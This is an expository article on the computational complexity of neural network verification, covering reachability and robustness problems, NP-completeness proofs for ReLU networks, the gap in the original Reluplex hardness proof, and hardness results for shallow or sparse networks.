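# The computational complexity of neural network verification

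## What a verification problem is and how its difficulty is measured

Neural network verification is the task of deciding, with mathematical certainty, whether a neural network has a stated property on every input from a stated set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, because the inputs are vectors of real numbers, so verification has to cover more than testing, which checks only finitely many. Computational complexity theory classifies decision problems by how the time or memory an algorithm needs grows with the size of the instance. Neural network verification problems range from those solvable in polynomial time to those that no algorithm can solve.

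A standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and returns five scores, the lowest of which determines the advice. A typical property sets a range for each input and a condition that the scores must meet. Ten such properties, some applied to all 45 networks, give 186 problems in the field's annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The first attempts at these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

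### Networks and specifications

A feedforward network passes a vector through a sequence of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together turn a vector x into f(Ax + b). Seen node by node, each node forms a weighted sum z of earlier values, adds its bias, and applies the activation to the result. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which maps z to max(0, z). A ReLU network applies it in every hidden node and leaves the output layer linear. An ℓ-layer network has ℓ − 1 hidden layers and a linear output layer, so a 2-layer network has one hidden layer. (Some authors also count the input as a layer.)

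ReLU is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. The identity and the "leaky" ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, where ReLU is flat, are also piecewise linear, but the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh are not. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, call a ReLU node active if its weighted sum is at least 0, so that it passes the sum on, and inactive if the sum is negative, so that it outputs 0. The activation pattern lists which nodes are active. For all inputs with the same pattern, the network computes a single linear function plus a constant.

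A specification has two parts, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. In Sälzer and Lange's definition, each part is a list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, such as 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3, and all of them must hold. The contest's query language, VNN-LIB, also allows "or" between such inequalities. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal grammar and semantics.

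Bollig includes a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of three ReLU nodes, and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, −x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

On the input (3, −1) the hidden nodes take the values 4, 0 and 1, so y = 3. On (3, 5) they take the values 0, 5 and 0, so y = 5. The difference h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂, and h₁ adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and 0 otherwise, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs.

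The question now is whether any input with x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 gives y ≤ 2/5. Since x₂ cannot be negative, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = 0, so only the first node has two cases to check. If it is active, then x₁ ≥ x₂ and y = x₁, so y ≤ 2/5 would imply x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ ≤ 4/5, which contradicts x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. If it is inactive, then x₁ < x₂ and y = x₂, and the same argument with x₁ and x₂ swapped gives a contradiction. The answer is therefore no. With 3/5 in place of 2/5, the answer would be yes, because the input (1/2, 1/2) gives y = 1/2.

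Each of the two cases was a system of linear inequalities, which is easy to solve even when it is large. The difficulty comes from the number of cases, because a network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. For the 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these patterns don't occur for any input, and solvers discard many at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

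### Reachability, verification and local robustness

The question about 2/5 was an instance of the reachability problem, which is to decide, given a network and a specification, whether some allowed input gives an output in the specified set. The verification problem is the complementary problem of deciding whether every allowed input gives an output in the required set. No allowed input gives y ≤ 2/5 exactly when every allowed input gives y > 2/5, so an algorithm for one problem also solves the other if its yes and no answers are swapped.

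An "unsafe" verdict needs only one witness, an input that violates the property, whereas a "safe" verdict requires proving an inequality for every input (Soltanalian, 2026, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*). The contest's rules reflect this difference. The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand, so when two tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must supply an input, which the organisers run on the network. They have no equally quick way to check a claim that the property holds. This asymmetry separates the complexity classes NP and coNP.

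In practice, people write the specification as a description of a counterexample, and the property holds if the description has no solution. When the required output set has several inequalities, a counterexample needs to violate only one of them, so the verification problem becomes a set of reachability problems, one for each inequality. Negating "≤" yields a strict inequality, but Wurm (2026) observes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this does not change the complexity class.

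Local robustness is the property that practitioners verify most often for image classifiers. It is defined at an input x⁰ and a radius ε, for a network that has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output. If the network assigns x⁰ to class c, it is locally robust at x⁰ when it predicts c for every input x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i. With n coordinates, these inputs form a box described by 2n linear inequalities. If ties count as failures, robustness fails exactly when some input in the box makes the output for another class j at least as large as the output for c. For each j, this condition is a linear inequality on the outputs, so local robustness with k classes comes down to k − 1 reachability questions. Measuring distance differently can change the form of the problem. For instance, a Euclidean ball needs a quadratic inequality.

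For example, suppose the three-node network labels an input "high" if its output is above 1/2 and "low" otherwise. The input (0.8, 0.3) has output 0.8, so its label is "high". With ε = 0.2, the first coordinate never falls below 0.6, so the label is robust. With ε = 0.3, the box contains (0.5, 0.3), which has output 0.5 and is therefore labelled "low", so the label is not robust.

### The size of an instance

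An instance of a verification problem consists of one network and one specification. (Contest instances also include a time limit, 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, but the theory does not use one.) Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the instance in bits, so every number in the instance must have a finite description. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) therefore restricts all weights and biases to rational numbers. This restriction doesn't matter in practice, because every finite floating-point number is rational. The network's inputs may still be arbitrary real numbers.

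Bollig writes each rational as a numerator and a denominator in binary, so the weight 1/1024 takes 1 bit for its numerator and 11 for its denominator. Because binary notation represents large numbers with few digits, an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the weights, rather than their number of digits, counts as exponential. Soltanalian treats the number of nodes plus nonzero coefficients and the length of the longest number as separate quantities, and "polynomial time" means polynomial in both.

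The number of layers and the number of inputs don't need to be counted separately here, because neither can exceed the number of nodes, which includes the input nodes. They matter when a theorem covers only networks with a fixed number of layers or inputs. For example, reachability for 2-layer networks is a different problem from reachability for all networks, and it could have been easier. The networks in the 2026 contest range from about 100 parameters, for the smallest in a set meant to test the verifiers themselves, to 138 million, for the image classifier VGGNet-16.

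### Reductions, hardness and completeness

Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If such a reduction exists, a fast algorithm for B yields a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

For example, the question whether local robustness fails can be reduced to reachability. A reduction in this sense must produce a single instance, so the k − 1 questions above have to be combined into one. The three-node network computes a maximum, and k − 2 copies of it, attached to the outputs, compute the largest output among the rival classes. Robustness fails exactly when this output minus the output for class c can be 0 or more. This is one reachability question about a network with 3(k − 2) additional ReLU nodes,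 or 294 for a classifier with 100 classes.

This construction shows only that deciding whether robustness fails is no harder than reachability. To prove that deciding robustness failure is hard, one must reduce a problem already known to be hard to it, by building a network for each instance of that problem.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it is also a member. Complete problems are the hardest in their class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all the others. Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete by correcting an earlier argument. The corresponding verification problem is coNP-complete.

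### The classes in order

| Class | Membership condition | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time | Does a system of linear inequalities have a real solution? |
| NP | Every yes-answer has a short certificate, checkable in polynomial time | Does some assignment of true and false satisfy a given Boolean formula? |
| coNP | Every no-answer has such a certificate | Is a Boolean formula true under every assignment? |
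| Σ₂ᵖ | The question has the form "there is a u such that for all v", followed by a condition checkable in polynomial time | Can one set the variables u so that a formula is true however one sets the variables v? |
| ∃ℝ | The problem reduces in polynomial time to whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution | Can one draw a given graph with straight edges and at most k crossings? |
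| PSPACE | An algorithm solves the problem with a polynomial amount of memory | Is a given level of the warehouse puzzle Sokoban solvable? |
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers every instance correctly | Does a given program ever halt? |

Σ₂ᵖ and its counterpart Π₂ᵖ, whose definition starts with "for all", form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for all" adds a level, and the hierarchy is the union of all the levels. PSPACE contains the whole hierarchy, because polynomial memory is enough to try every combination of choices one after another.

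*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) collects known results on how the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, relates to other complexity classes. ∃ℝ contains NP, since one can write a Boolean formula as a condition on real numbers, with p = 1 for "p is true" and p = 0 for "p is false". Canny proved in 1988 that it lies inside PSPACE. Its relationship to the polynomial hierarchy is open. Placing ∃ℝ in NP would require short certificates that a solution exists. Writing out the solution doesn't always work, since a solution to x² = 2 has infinitely many digits, and nobody has found another kind of short certificate for large systems of polynomials.

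Nearly all the gaps between these classes are conjectures. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, so in principle every class in the table except the last could be the same. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, that NP ≠ coNP and that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are all distinct. Schaefer and colleagues describe NP = ∃ℝ as not ruled out but usually considered unlikely. A claim that an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm therefore always carries the condition "unless P = NP". Undecidability results need no such condition, because undecidable problems are known to lie outside PSPACE.

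### What moves a problem from one class to another

The activation function determines the kind of constraint a network imposes on its values. Piecewise-linear activations give linear constraints, and squaring gives polynomial ones. Tanh gives constraints that involve the exponential function, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that the decidability of exact verification for such networks depends on contested hypotheses.

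The answer to a verification problem can also depend on the arithmetic. Roy and colleagues point out that computers run networks in finite-precision floating-point numbers, while many solvers treat them as functions on the real numbers, and the results can differ. This caused a problem in the contest, whose earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tool could therefore give a counterexample to a property that held, so two contradictory verdicts could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but no longer counts as evidence against a tool that claimed the opposite. Theorists also have to choose between real and finite-precision arithmetic, and the choice can change the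 complexity class.

Another factor is the network's shape, meaning its number of layers, nodes per layer and inputs. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), limiting the number of nodes per layer cannot by itself make verification tractable. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies networks with only four nodes per layer. For these networks, reachability is NP-complete when the input passes through once. If the output can be fed back as input repeatedly, the system can simulate any computer program, so unbounded reachability is undecidable, like the halting problem.

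Verification problems also differ in the quantifiers their properties use. Reachability has one quantifier, "there is". Backdoor detection has two, since it means deciding whether there is a small patch such that the network assigns every image carrying it to the attacker's class. Wurm shows that, for piecewise-linear networks and quantifiers that range over inputs, the number of alternations places the problem in the corresponding level of the polynomial hierarchy, by a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985. The quantifiers must range only over inputs because the weights are then known constants, which keeps the constraints linear. If the weights are also unknown, because memory faults may have altered them, the constraints contain products of two unknowns. Verification then becomes ∃ℝ-complete even for networks whose nodes all compute the identity, for which the usual verification problems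 are in P.

Finally, the network may take a graph instead of a vector as its input. Unlike an ordinary feedforward network, whose input vector has a fixed length, a graph neural network accepts graphs with any number of nodes, so "every input" can range over infinitely many graphs.

### What worst-case hardness means for one trained network

A hardness theorem concerns an infinite family of instances. Verification of ReLU networks is coNP-hard, so no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in polynomial time unless P = NP. A single trained network with a single specification has a fixed size and one right answer, so the concept of a growth rate doesn't apply to it, and a solver may solve it in a second. The ACAS Xu networks all have the same architecture, yet the original running times on them differed by orders of magnitude, so size alone is a poor predictor of running time.

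Because of the theorem, a verification tool must accept at least one limitation. It may take exponential time on some instances, handle only a special kind of network, or sometimes answer "unknown", which scores zero points in the contest. It may also risk giving wrong answers. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, estimates the range of the outputs from samples, and its developers describe its "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

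The contest's benchmarks also suggest that real instances vary in difficulty. The team that proposed the CIFAR-100 image benchmark removed the images that a simple bounding method could verify, because they would have made the benchmark too easy. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network as one that computes the same function but has more nodes that can be either active or inactive on the allowed inputs, which makes the same property harder to verify. The difficulty for current solvers therefore depends partly on how the network represents its function.

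Soltanalian studied whether verification stays hard when a network's weights are slightly randomised. In his model, an adversary picks a network, then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise and is clipped and rounded. He proves that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of all networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This holds even for networks with a single hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and a fixed noise level of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). Under that assumption, the hardness does not depend on weights that match exactly. However, the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not claim that typical trained networks are usually hard to verify.

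Upper bounds apply to practice more directly than lower bounds do. An algorithm that verifies every network of some kind in polynomial time will do so for any trained network of that kind, although the polynomial may be too large for the algorithm to be useful.

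## Why reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a solver for ReLU networks and tested it on the ACAS Xu family. In an appendix, they argued that reachability, the problem the solver addresses, is NP-complete. The claim is correct, but each half of their argument had a gap. Sälzer and Lange (2021) identified and closed both gaps in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

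The theorem holds for rational weights and biases, rational linear specifications and real inputs. Its proof has two halves, membership in NP and NP-hardness.

### The activation pattern as a certificate

Suppose an allowed input does give an output in the specified set. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern of that input as the certificate, which takes one bit per ReLU node. To check it, one introduces a variable for each input and for the value y of each node, writes z for the node's weighted sum plus bias, and collects the following constraints:

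- the inequalities of the specification, unchanged
- for each active node, z ≥ 0 and y = z
- for each inactive node, z ≤ 0 and y = 0
- for each output node, y = z

Since the weights are constants, every z is a linear expression in the other variables, and the whole list is a linear program whose size is proportional to that of the instance. Polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether a linear program has a solution.

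If the linear program for a pattern of active and inactive nodes has a solution, the equations force each node variable to equal the value that the network computes, so the solution contains an input that answers the reachability question. Conversely, any input that answers the question has such a pattern, and its node values solve the linear program for that pattern. A node whose weighted sum is exactly 0 can be treated as active or inactive, because it outputs 0 either way.

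The three-node network that computes the larger of two numbers shows how this works. The question was whether some input with x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 gives an output of at most 3/5. If the first two nodes are active and the third is inactive, the output is x₁, and the program reduces to x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ 3/5, which the point (3/5, 2/5) satisfies. If all three nodes are active, the program requires both x₂ ≥ 0 and −x₂ ≥ 0, so x₂ = 0 and x₁ ≥ 1, which contradicts x₁ ≤ 3/5. The second pattern has no solution, but NP requires only one valid certificate for each yes-instance.

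Only the pattern has to be guessed, so reachability takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes is fixed in advance. With no ReLU nodes, solving a single linear program is enough. Proving that a network is safe requires ruling out every pattern. If a pattern's linear program has no solution, there is always a short proof, which combines the constraints to reach a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. But a safety proof built this way may need exponentially many of these short proofs.

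Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to avoid trying the patterns one by one. It lets a node's value be temporarily inconsistent with its weighted sum, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a node into active and inactive cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues report that on the ACAS Xu properties, the nested splits stayed well below a depth of 300, the number of ReLU nodes.

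The certificate extends easily to other activations and specifications. In the journal version, Sälzer and Lange allow any piecewise-linear activation with rational coefficients, and the certificate records which piece each node uses. If the activation jumps, as a step function does, a piece can exclude one of its endpoints, so the linear program needs strict inequalities. Sälzer and Lange give each strict inequality an extra variable that measures how far it is from failing, and check that these variables can all be nonzero at once. If the specification contains an "or", the certificate also records which alternative holds. Bollig proves membership in NP for a larger language, whose formulas can refer to several networks at once and can state that a network does *not* map a given input to a given output. According to Wurm, all such arguments are the one-quantifier case of Sontag's 1985 theorem.

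### Why the input itself needs a size bound

Katz and colleagues chose a different certificate, the input x. Running the network on x and checking the specification takes time polynomial in the sizes of the network and x. However, a certificate for NP must have length polynomial in the size of the *instance*, and the 2017 proof gives no bound on the number of digits in x. The inputs range over the real numbers, most of which have no finite description. Even if a rational solution exists, it could conceivably need exponentially many digits.

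The number of digits in a solution can grow with the network. Suppose a network has d hidden layers of one node each, every hidden node doubles its input, and the output must be exactly 1. The only solution is x = 2⁻ᵈ, whose denominator has d + 1 binary digits. That is short enough for NP, but showing that no ReLU network forces much faster growth requires a proof.

Sälzer and Lange's proof avoids the issue by using the activation pattern as the certificate, since the pattern has a fixed length and the linear-programming algorithm finds the input. In the journal version they also derive the missing bound on the size of the input. Once the pattern is fixed, the solutions are those of a linear program with rational coefficients. If such a program is solvable, it has a solution of polynomial size, because one can find a solution by turning some of the inequalities into equations and solving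 those. Cramer's rule expresses each coordinate as a quotient of two determinants, and the number of digits in these determinants grows only polynomially. The input is therefore also a valid certificate, although this justification relies on the activation pattern. Katz and colleagues published an extended version of their paper in 2021, and Sälzer and Lange note that it still lacks the bound.

Another natural proof of membership in NP translates the problem into a mixed-integer program, but it has a related gap. The translation, which some verifiers use, represents each ReLU node with a variable b that must be 0 or 1. It writes the weighted sum as z = y − s, with y and s nonnegative, and adds y ≤ M(1 − b) and s ≤ Mb for a large constant M. If b = 0, then s = 0 and y = z, so the node is active. If b = 1, then y = 0 and the node is inactive. Deciding whether such a program has a solution is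 in NP, so the proof works if a suitable M exists. Sälzer and Lange point out that M must be at least as large as any value the weighted sum can take, and that such an M is guaranteed to exist only if the specification bounds every input coordinate. The size bound fills this gap too, because even with unbounded inputs, a yes-instance has a solution in which all node values have polynomially many digits, and one can choose M large enough for those values.

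### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The proof shows that reachability is NP-hard by reducing 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, to it. A 3-SAT instance is a Boolean formula made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

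Wurm gives a version of the reduction in which the network counts satisfied clauses. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has n inputs, two hidden layers and one output, with 4n + 2m + 1 nodes besides the inputs. The input xᵢ stands for the variable Xᵢ, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

The first hidden layer has four nodes per variable, which the next layer combines into two literal values:

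- tᵢ = 2·max(0, xᵢ − ½) − 2·max(0, xᵢ − 1), for the literal Xᵢ
- fᵢ = 2·max(0, ½ − xᵢ) − 2·max(0, −xᵢ), for the literal ¬Xᵢ

As xᵢ rises from ½ to 1, tᵢ rises from 0 to 1, and as xᵢ falls from ½ to 0, fᵢ rises from 0 to 1. Each is constant outside its range. At most one of the two is positive, and both are 0 when xᵢ = ½.

The second hidden layer has two nodes per clause. If s is the sum of the clause's three literal values, the clause value is max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1). This equals s when s is at most 1 and equals 1 when s is larger, so a clause with three true literals counts the same as a clause with one. The output node adds up the clause values.

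For example, the formula (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) is true unless all three variables have the same truth value. With n = 3 variables and m = 2 clauses, its network has 17 nodes, with 12 in the first hidden layer, 4 in the second and 1 in the output layer. At the satisfying input (1, 1, 0), the four first-layer nodes for each of x₁ and x₂ have the values ½, 0, 0, 0, and those for x₃ have the values 0, 0, ½, 0. Doubling and subtracting gives t₁ = t₂ = 1 and f₃ = 1, with the other literal values equal to 0, so the clause sums are 2 and 1. The second-layer nodes have the values 2 and 1 for the first clause and 1 and 0 for the second, so the output is (2 − 1) + (1 − 0) = 2. The table compares this input with three others.

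| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | t₁, t₂, t₃ | f₁, f₂, f₃ | Clause sums | Clause values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.2 |

On Boolean inputs, where every coordinate is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. No other real input gives a larger output than the best truth assignment. Wurm proves this by rounding each coordinate to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise, and showing that this rounding never decreases the output.

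If the rounded assignment makes a clause false, all three of its literals are false. For a literal Xᵢ, this means xᵢ was at most ½, so tᵢ was already 0 before rounding. For a literal ¬Xᵢ, it means xᵢ was above ½, so fᵢ was 0. The clause sum at the original point is therefore 0, and the clause contributes nothing. Every other clause contributes at most 1 before rounding and exactly 1 after. In the last row of the table, (0.8, 0.6, 0.3) has output 1.2 and rounds to (1, 1, 0), which has output 2.

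The largest output over all real inputs is therefore m if the formula is satisfiable, and at most m − 1 if it isn't. The reachability instance is this network with unrestricted inputs and the output condition y ≥ m. Constructing it takes time linear in the length of the formula, so reachability is NP-hard.

The construction also shows that the hardness doesn't depend on long numbers or deep networks. If no clause repeats a literal, every weight and bias lies between −2 and 2, however large the formula is. The network always has two hidden layers.

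### The flaw in the original hardness proof

The reduction by Katz and colleagues follows the same general plan with simpler parts. The literal Xᵢ has the value xᵢ, and ¬Xᵢ has the value 1 − xᵢ. A clause whose literal values add up to s has the value 1 − max(0, 1 − s), and the output y is the sum of the clause values. On Boolean inputs, this network also counts satisfied clauses. On other inputs it can overcount, so the proof must exclude those inputs.

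The input specification cannot do this alone, because any list of linear inequalities that holds at 0 and at 1 also holds everywhere in between. Katz and colleagues therefore restrict each xᵢ to the interval from 0 to 1 and add a small piece of network, a "gadget", for each variable. With a small constant ε, it computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

and the output specification requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They state that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or of 1. If that were true, the rest of the argument would work for any ε below 1/(m + 3), since a clause with no true literal would then pull the total below the required m(1 − ε).

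Sälzer and Lange show that the statement is false. The gadget's output lies between 0 and ε for every x from 0 to 1, so the requirement excludes none of these values. At x = 2ε, for instance, both terms are 0, and 0 is an allowed output.

The original reduction turns every 3-SAT formula into a yes-instance of reachability, because setting every input to ½ always satisfies the conditions. Every literal then has the value ½, so each clause sum is 3/2, each clause value is 1, and the output is m. For example, (X ∨ X ∨ X) ∧ (¬X ∨ ¬X ∨ ¬X) is unsatisfiable, since it requires X to be both true and false, yet the input x = ½ gives y = 2, as if both clauses were satisfied.

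Sälzer and Lange also reject a hardness proof that Ruan and colleagues published in 2018. The proof uses the sign function and treats all negative numbers as "false". But replacing one negative number with another can change the sign of a sum, since 2 − 3 is negative and 2 − 1 is positive. Here too, real inputs can satisfy the conditions without corresponding to a truth assignment.

### Forcing or tolerating non-Boolean inputs

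Sälzer and Lange's repair keeps the clause network and replaces the gadget with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½.

The first two terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so the gadget's graph is a V with a minimum value of −½. The gadget outputs 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The output specification now requires the gadget's output to be 0 for every variable and the clause total to equal m. Any input that meets these conditions is Boolean and is therefore a satisfying assignment, so the inputs need no restriction.

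A small change to the specification would also have fixed the original gadget. For x between 0 and 1 and ε below ½, the gadget outputs ε only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring an output of exactly ε, instead of one between 0 and ε, would have forced Boolean inputs. According to Sälzer and Lange, the 2021 version by Katz and colleagues repairs the hardness proof in a slightly different way from their own repair.

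The repaired network still contains nodes that compute the identity, which a strict ReLU network can't have in its hidden layers. In the journal version, Sälzer and Lange replace each with two ReLU nodes, using the equation z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), so hardness holds for networks with ReLU nodes alone. They also show that a single hidden layer is enough for hardness.

Wurm's network, by contrast, allows non-Boolean inputs, but none of them gives a larger output than the truth assignment it rounds to. For the unsatisfiable formula above, the output at x = ½ is 0 instead of 2, and no real input gives more than 1. The network needs four first-layer nodes per variable, while the repaired gadget needs two, but a single inequality on a single output is then enough.

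Subtracting m − 1 from the network's output gives a network whose output exceeds 0 on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Positivity, the problem of deciding whether a single-output network exceeds 0 on some real input, is therefore also NP-hard.

Adding one more output to the network shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is locally robust is coNP-hard. The score of class 1 is the number computed by Wurm's network, and the score of class 2 is the constant m − ½. At the input (½, …, ½), the scores are 0 and m − ½, so the network predicts class 2. The inputs within ε = ½ of this point in each coordinate are all the points with coordinates between 0 and 1, including every truth assignment. If the formula is satisfiable, one of these assignments gives class 1 the score m and changes the prediction. If it is unsatisfiable, class 1 never scores more than m − 1, so the prediction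 is the same throughout the box. For the formula with three variables, the score of class 2 is 3/2, and moving from (½, ½, ½) to (1, 1, 0) raises the score of class 1 from 0 to 2, so the network isn't robust at that radius.

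## How small or regular a network can be and still be hard to verify

The clause-counting network has only two hidden layers and small weights. A network could be simpler still, with one hidden layer, very few distinct weights or only a few nodes per layer, and random noise could disrupt any exact relations among its weights. Of the cases researchers have settled, only networks with a single node per layer are easy to verify.

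### One hidden layer and few connections

Sälzer and Lange reduce 3-SAT to reachability for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the hidden layer has 2n + m ReLU nodes. The output y is the difference of two sums:

- the sum over all variables of max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½), which is the distance between xᵢ and ½
- the sum over all clauses of max(0, 1 − s), where s adds up the clause's literal values, xᵢ for Xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ for ¬Xᵢ

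The input specification restricts every xᵢ to the interval from 0 to 1, and the output specification is y = n/2. Each distance is then at most ½, with equality only at 0 and 1, and the second sum is a nonnegative penalty. The output can therefore reach n/2 only if every input is Boolean and every clause has a true literal. For the formula (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃), the output is 3/2 at the satisfying input (1, 1, 0). It is 1/2 at (1, 1, 1), where the penalty for the second clause is 1, and 0 at (½, ½, ½).

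The reduction depends on the box because, without it, the input x = 2 would contribute a distance of 3/2, enough to offset a false clause. Both specifications are "simple" in Sälzer and Lange's sense: each inequality contains only one variable.

Verification remains hard even when the network's connections are limited. In another reduction, no ReLU node has more than one input with a nonzero weight. Each clause has its own output, the sum of its literal values, and one more output sums the gadgets |xᵢ − ½| − ½ over all variables. The specification requires each clause output to be at least 1 and the gadget output to be 0.

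As printed, this proof has a gap because it leaves the inputs unrestricted. A gadget is negative between 0 and 1 and positive outside that interval, so the values of two gadgets can cancel. For example, the formula (X ∨ X ∨ X) ∧ (¬X ∨ ¬X ∨ ¬X) ∧ (Y ∨ Y ∨ Y) is unsatisfiable, but the input with ½ for X and 3/2 for Y meets every condition. Its clause sums are 3/2, 3/2 and 9/2, and its gadget values, −½ and ½, add up to 0. Restricting the inputs to the interval from 0 to 1 closes the gap, since no gadget can then be positive, and the specification stays simple.

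That network also contains identity nodes. For networks without them, Sälzer and Lange state that reachability is NP-hard even if every node has at most two inputs with nonzero weights.

### Few distinct weights

Sälzer and Lange prove that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, reachability with simple specifications is NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases all belong to {−c, 0, d}. For example, it is NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1.

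For general c and d, such a network cannot compute 1 − x in one step, so negation needs another method. Each variable gets two inputs, x and x̄. The output specification requires −cx − cx̄ to be 0, which forces x̄ = −x. It also requires

d − c·max(0, −cx) − c·max(0, dx)

to be 0, which happens only at x = 1/c and x = −d/c². These two numbers stand for true and false, and chains of nodes that multiply by −c supply the other constants. The resulting networks have six hidden layers and 2n + 1 outputs, so this theorem does not combine with the previous one. Whether three weight values suffice for hardness with a single hidden layer is a separate question.

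If c = d, the proof also works without the value 0. All weights and biases then belong to {−c, c}, and every node connects to every node in the next layer. Giving x and x̄ the same weight makes them cancel, which has the effect of a zero weight on x. In deeper layers, the network has two copies of each node and gives them opposite weights to get the same effect. Extra inputs with fixed values cancel unwanted biases. Cancelling x and x̄ relies on the condition x̄ = −x in the input specification. Because this condition involves two variables, this version of the proof needs arbitrary linear specifications instead of simple ones.

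### One output and any input region

Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network is hard to verify over a box from 0 to 1. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output over any input set that contains a ball around some point, however small.

Froese and colleagues compare their result with two older ones. The journal version of the Reluplex paper, which they date to 2022, covers networks with one hidden layer over the unit cube but needs at least d + 1 outputs for d inputs. A 2018 proof by Weng and colleagues needs only one output but an unbounded number of layers. Froese and colleagues describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open until their work, although Sälzer and Lange's reduction already covers it for inputs in a box.

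The proof starts by reducing Positive Cut to positivity for networks without biases. Positive Cut asks whether the vertices of a graph with integer edge weights, some of them negative, can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight.

Positive Cut is NP-hard because Densest Cut, a known NP-hard problem, reduces to it. Densest Cut asks whether some split of an unweighted graph has more than a fraction a/b of all possible edges between its two sides. The reduction adds an edge between every unconnected pair of vertices, then gives the original edges weight b − a and the new ones weight −a. (Froese and colleagues multiply both weights by b, which doesn't change the sign of a split's weight.) If e of the p vertex pairs across a split are original edges, the split's weight is (b − a)e − a(p − e) = be − ap, which is positive exactly when e/p > a/b.

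The network for a weighted graph has one input per vertex and two hidden nodes per edge. For an edge between i and j with weight w, the nodes compute max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) and max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ), and both have output weight w. Their contributions add up to w·|xᵢ − xⱼ|, so the whole network computes

φ(x) = the sum over all edges of w·|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If x assigns 1 to the vertices in one group and 0 to the others, φ(x) is the weight of that split. A split with positive weight therefore gives an input with positive output.

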